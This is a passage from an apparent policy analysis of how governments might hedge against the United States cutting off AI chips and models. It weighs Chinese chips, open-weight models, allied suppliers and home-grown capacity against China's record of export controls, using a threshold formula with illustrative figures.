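A supplier's record of abandonment affects only p in the rule. The terms h, s and L depend on the partner's own economy and on what other suppliers can offer, while q and E depend on how the supplier treats hedgers. A partner might estimate q and E from past punishments, but a state can be harsh to hedgers and still never abandon a loyal partner.

A government that rejects reputation theory therefore uses the same rule and estimates p from the supplier's interests. Suppose, as before, that the supplier cuts a partner off in 5 per cent of tests when its interests favour supply and in 40 per cent when they do not. Its interests favour supply today, but there is a chance v that they will have turned by the next test. Then

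p = 0.05(1 − v) + 0.40v.

This exceeds 17 per cent when v is above about one-third. Where nobody would punish the hedge, a v of 5 per cent is enough to justify hedging. A government could think the abandonment of Afghanistan irrelevant and still hedge because it expected a chip shortage, an election or a security scare to change what Washington wanted.

American interests in chips and models have shifted repeatedly, as Washington's reversals over the H20 showed. The June 2026 order, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented, is an even better example, because a partner that judged Washington only by its record of supplying models would have had no warning.

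Another cut-off followed in November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The order came a week after new American limits on Chinese access to computing power took effect, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. It applied both to Singapore, which had signed the Pax Silica Declaration and, eleven days earlier, the San Francisco Declaration, and to Indonesia, which had signed the founding agreement of China's rival organisation.

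Nvidia made that decision, and Washington may not have wanted it to go so far, but a buyer in Singapore doesn't get the servers either way. The most likely reason is that Chinese companies rent computing power in the region, so the decision probably had to do with the buyers' location and American policy towards China. Neither a record of loyalty to Washington nor a low opinion of American character would have helped a buyer predict the decision.

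### The draft letter of August 2026

Washington has considered making it harder for partners to hedge. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of June's statement on AI opportunity. According to the Reuters story carried by GDN Online, the drafters wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They urged governments to "choose deliberately" but did not name China.

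They evidently had the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in mind. RFE/RL (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Uzbekistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had 38 members by 19 August. The leak came only five days before that count, so the growth in membership is poor evidence of how governments reacted to it.

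Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. It had joined Pax Silica on 25 June, when its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed in Washington (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), an American official explained the objection, doubting that a country could credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to China's competing vision. Lim and Cooper put this ambiguity at the centre of hedging, and the official was describing how it looks to the protector.

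The State Department has apparently never sent the letter. It refused to comment on the leak, and a week later it had not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Al Manassa reported that the letter had not been sent and was not a binding decision. By 13 September Washington was still only "signaling" that a country might not be able to sit on both sides, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. There seem to be no later public reports that the letter was delivered, though diplomats could have delivered it or made the same point privately.

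Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan responded to the leak before receiving the letter. Kazakh officials made no public comment, but on 18 August the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research together, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The two countries were also working on AI models for managing water. Uzbekistan belongs to WAICO and wants more American technology. On 24 August, the presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev said that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models and that Chinese open models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he added.

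The threshold helps explain why the threat did so little. Suppose joining WAICO costs Kazakhstan 1 and would cover 10 of the 100 it would lose if Washington cut it off. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent, so Kazakhstan should join if it puts the risk of a cutoff at 12 per cent. If WAICO membership also brings a 30 per cent chance of losing a Pax Silica membership worth 5, the threshold rises to (1 + 1.5) ÷ 10, or 25 per cent, and Kazakhstan should leave WAICO at the same 12 per cent risk.

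Kazakhstan stayed in WAICO despite the American threat. Kazakh officials may have thought that Washington would not carry it out, since the United States wants Kazakhstan as a potential source of critical minerals. Or cooperation with China may be valuable enough on its own to justify membership. If joint projects brought in 3 more than they would without membership, WAICO would be worth joining even with the punishment and no risk of an American cut-off. Khodjaev's remarks fit this second explanation, since he talked about price and quality and did not mention the danger of losing American supply. By the test above, Uzbekistan is diversifying. A threat aimed at hedgers would change such a government's decision only if it outweighed the whole value of trade with China, and Pax Silica has so far offered its members little money.

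The other 34 addressees had no Chinese membership to give up, so the draft required almost nothing of them at the time. It also covered only membership, so a government could stay out of WAICO, buy Chinese chips, run Chinese models and still comply with the quoted passages.

The letter might even strengthen the case for a second supplier. A partner that drops its Chinese options becomes easier to hold up, as in the data-centre example. A partner that received an ultimatum two months after losing access to American models might also raise its estimate of p. The letter would then increase both sides of the inequality, and officials in Washington could not be sure which would increase more.

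### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to companies in China. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That is about as many Nvidia chips as a single Saudi company, Humain, originally said it would buy. The 910C has about a third of the computing speed of Nvidia's B200, which went on sale earlier.

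Huawei fills Chinese orders first, and Chinese firms would hardly have ordered so many American H200s if Huawei could supply them. A foreign government that wanted to replace its Nvidia chips after a cut-off would therefore face a long wait. The assumption that a hedge covers 60 per cent of the loss is far too generous for Huawei chips, and even 30 per cent may be optimistic.

Buyers also risk punishment. In May 2025 the American export-control bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break its rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would run a national AI system on Huawei hardware, with 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the government distanced itself from the project. Eighteen months later Nvidia halted shipments to four countries, including Malaysia, so avoiding Huawei did not secure Malaysia's American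 supply.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models are a much better hedge than Chinese chips. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can download and run the model, and neither Washington nor Beijing can then switch it off. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the former Biden official Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin", as more governments called for AI sovereignty.

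A downloaded model would have been useful protection in June, when the service stopped but customers' own computers kept working. It would not help a data centre waiting for chips, and it falls behind unless the developer keeps publishing new versions. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study for the American congressional commission on China, describes open development and rapid deployment as China's national approach to AI. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) were more cautious in *Beyond DeepSeek*. They found that Chinese government support had greatly helped open-weight models but might not continue, and they doubted that companies could keep making money from models they give away.

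Their caution soon looked justified. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not using them online through the developer. The commerce ministry described the changes as routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

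The models Beijing proposes to control are the ones that best insure a foreign government, since nobody can take away a model on the government's own servers. A government that uses a Chinese model over the internet can lose access in an evening, as happened with Fable. The controls were still a proposal, and Chinese companies have not stopped publishing models. A state-affiliated account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The companies can therefore still release models abroad, but Beijing now supervises those releases more closely. A cautious ministry would now download the models it needs and keep engineers who can maintain them without outside help.

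### Allied and home-grown capacity

A partner can also turn to a second ally. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere sell models, and European companies run data centres, so a government can replace some American services without going to China. Chips are harder to replace, because American firms design nearly all the advanced AI processors sold outside China and American rules cover most chips made in foreign factories. A European model running on Nvidia chips protects its users from another order like the one in June, but it would not protect them for long if chip deliveries stopped.

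The same limit applies to governments that build their own capacity. seldon.report's *2 November 2026* (2026), a daily news digest, mentions that Seoul had doubled its spending on sovereign computing power. A year earlier, Nvidia had announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies. Korea would keep those chips if Washington changed its policy, but would have to replace them within a few years.

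Rough, invented figures illustrate how the options compare for a partner that would lose 100 in a general cut-off of American chips and models. The order is more reliable than the thresholds.

| Hedge | Cost (h) | Expected punishment (qE) | Share of loss covered (s) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight models and staff to run them | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Models and cloud services from a second ally | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 15% |
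| Data centres, models and engineers at home | 15 | 0 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Huawei chips for part of the country's capacity | 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |

A partner that had seen no abandonment and put the risk of it at 12 per cent would only download some models. After the June suspension it would add a second ally, and after a serious abandonment it would consider building at home. It would not buy Huawei chips at any of the risks in the earlier table. A government that the United States already refuses to supply would decide differently, since Washington has few ways left to punish it.

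Each row covers one hedge in isolation. But a partner that already has open-weight models gains less from a second ally's models, because both protect against the same loss. It would do better to spend any additional money on spare chips.

### China's record as a supplier

A rival supplier can cut a buyer off too, and China has done so repeatedly.

| When | What China did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
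| 2010 | Rare-earth shipments to Japan stalled for about two months, though Beijing denied imposing an embargo | Japan had detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands |
| 2020 | Imposed tariffs or informal bans on Australian barley, wine and coal, and lifted most of them in 2023 and 2024 | Australia had called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 |
| 2021 | Blocked Lithuanian goods at customs | Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under its own name |
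| October 2025 | Required foreign firms to get Chinese approval to export some goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths | Trade conflict with the United States |
| February 2026 | Placed 20 Japanese organisations under export restrictions | Quarrel over Japanese remarks about Taiwan |

The October 2025 measure had the widest reach. It covered goods made outside China, particularly chip and AI components, if they contained even trace amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, according to the summary accompanying a translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It worked much like the American foreign direct product rule, so a Korean or German firm with no part in the trade conflict could have needed Beijing's permission to sell to its own customers.

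China suspended that rule within weeks as part of its truce with Washington. The law firm Pillsbury saw the suspension as a sign that Beijing would use export controls in wider trade talks, and noted that some of China's other mineral restrictions stayed in force. China also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). Washington suspended its own ownership rule, which had covered Nexperia, for a similar period. Companies in other countries got a year of relief that either government could decide not to renew.

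China imposed new restrictions during the truce. Digital Policy Alert's *Export control order including 20 Japanese entities under dual-use export control restrictions* (2026) lists the February order against Japan as still in force. China later added 14 EU organisations to its control list and in June strengthened its system for reporting illegal exports of strategic minerals, as CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* describes.

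Under reputation theory, all this should count against China just as Afghanistan and the Iran deal count against the United States. Many of China's measures punished a particular political act, but buyers that avoid offending Beijing are still exposed. Keeping quiet about Taiwan is itself a concession, and Nexperia's customers lost supplies over a dispute they had nothing to do with. Under current-interest theory, China looks more reliable for now. Its AI companies want foreign customers and Beijing wants Chinese technology to spread, so China has good reason to keep supplying. That reason will weaken once the customers have no alternative supplier.

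The threshold can take China's unreliability into account. If China fails to deliver with a chance f just when the partner needs it, the hedge covers only s(1 − f) of the loss. In the first example, with a threshold of 17 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that China fails too | Threshold for hedging with China |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 12% | 19% |
| 28% | 23% |
| 40% | 28% |

Suppose a partner has just seen Washington drop an important ally and now puts its own risk of being dropped at 28 per cent. It would roughly break even by hedging with China if it thought China thoroughly unreliable, and would gain if it thought China at least as reliable as the United States. This calculation assumes that the two suppliers fail independently. But a war over Taiwan would probably stop Taiwanese chips from reaching American firms and Chinese exports from reaching American allies in the same week,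 and a Chinese hedge would then be worth very little to those allies.

Japan responded to the 2010 episode by finding another friendly supplier. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz put 250 million dollars into Lynas, an Australian rare-earth company, and over the next decade or so China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60. The hedge helped, but Japan still had a good deal to lose when China restricted exports again in 2026.

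### Which hedges harm a safety coalition

A hedge that suits the partner may still damage the coalition, and buying Huawei chips is the most worrying case. Washington attaches customer checks and security conditions to American chips sold to the Gulf, but these would not apply to a data centre full of Huawei processors. Unless the host imposed its own, an unknown group could rent enough computing power there to train a dangerous model without anyone asking what it was doing. The host would also depend on Huawei for repairs, giving it a reason to oppose new restrictions on China's chipmakers.

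The effect on China is less clear. While Huawei can't meet demand at home, each chip it sells abroad is one that a Chinese developer doesn't get, so exports might slow the most capable Chinese models for a year or two. But over a longer period, the revenue would help Huawei build more factories. For anyone who thinks export controls improve safety by limiting China's computing power, that later growth is the greater concern.

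Open-weight models pose a different problem because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards, and developers cannot recall them. But a ministry that downloads a Chinese model adds little to this danger, because criminals could already download the same files. The damage to a coalition is political. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on such models will hesitate to support a rule that requires testing before release, or bans publishing the most dangerous models, if that rule would stop its updates. The government could limit the damage by testing the models it adopts and sharing the results, which the safety institutes already know how to do.

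Buying from a second ally can make a coalition stronger. In the data-centre example, one past abandonment put the risk of a cut-off or hold-up at 46 per cent, just above the 44 per cent the government could accept. If a backup supplier in that ally reduced the loss from 25 to 10, the government could accept a risk of up to 20 ÷ 30, or 67 per cent. It would then enter the American partnership it would otherwise have refused, and accept its security conditions.

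A backup supplier also gives weaker members some of the leverage that, on Mattes's evidence, worried states need to obtain safeguards. A Gulf state with a credible European or Korean alternative might be able to insist that Washington give notice before revoking a licence, and the coalition could get firmer commitments from both sides.

The second supplier has to accept the same rules as the first, however. A new French or Korean developer that trained frontier models without safety tests would give its American rivals one more reason not to slow down. Friendly governments could reduce this risk by making public money for their own developers conditional on the tests they expect of American ones.

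Under the August draft, by contrast, Washington could have excluded Kazakhstan for belonging to WAICO, however carefully Kazakhstan screened its data centres' customers. A member that stayed out of WAICO could have kept its seat even if it filled its data centres with Huawei chips and screened nobody, although American export rules might still have applied to it.
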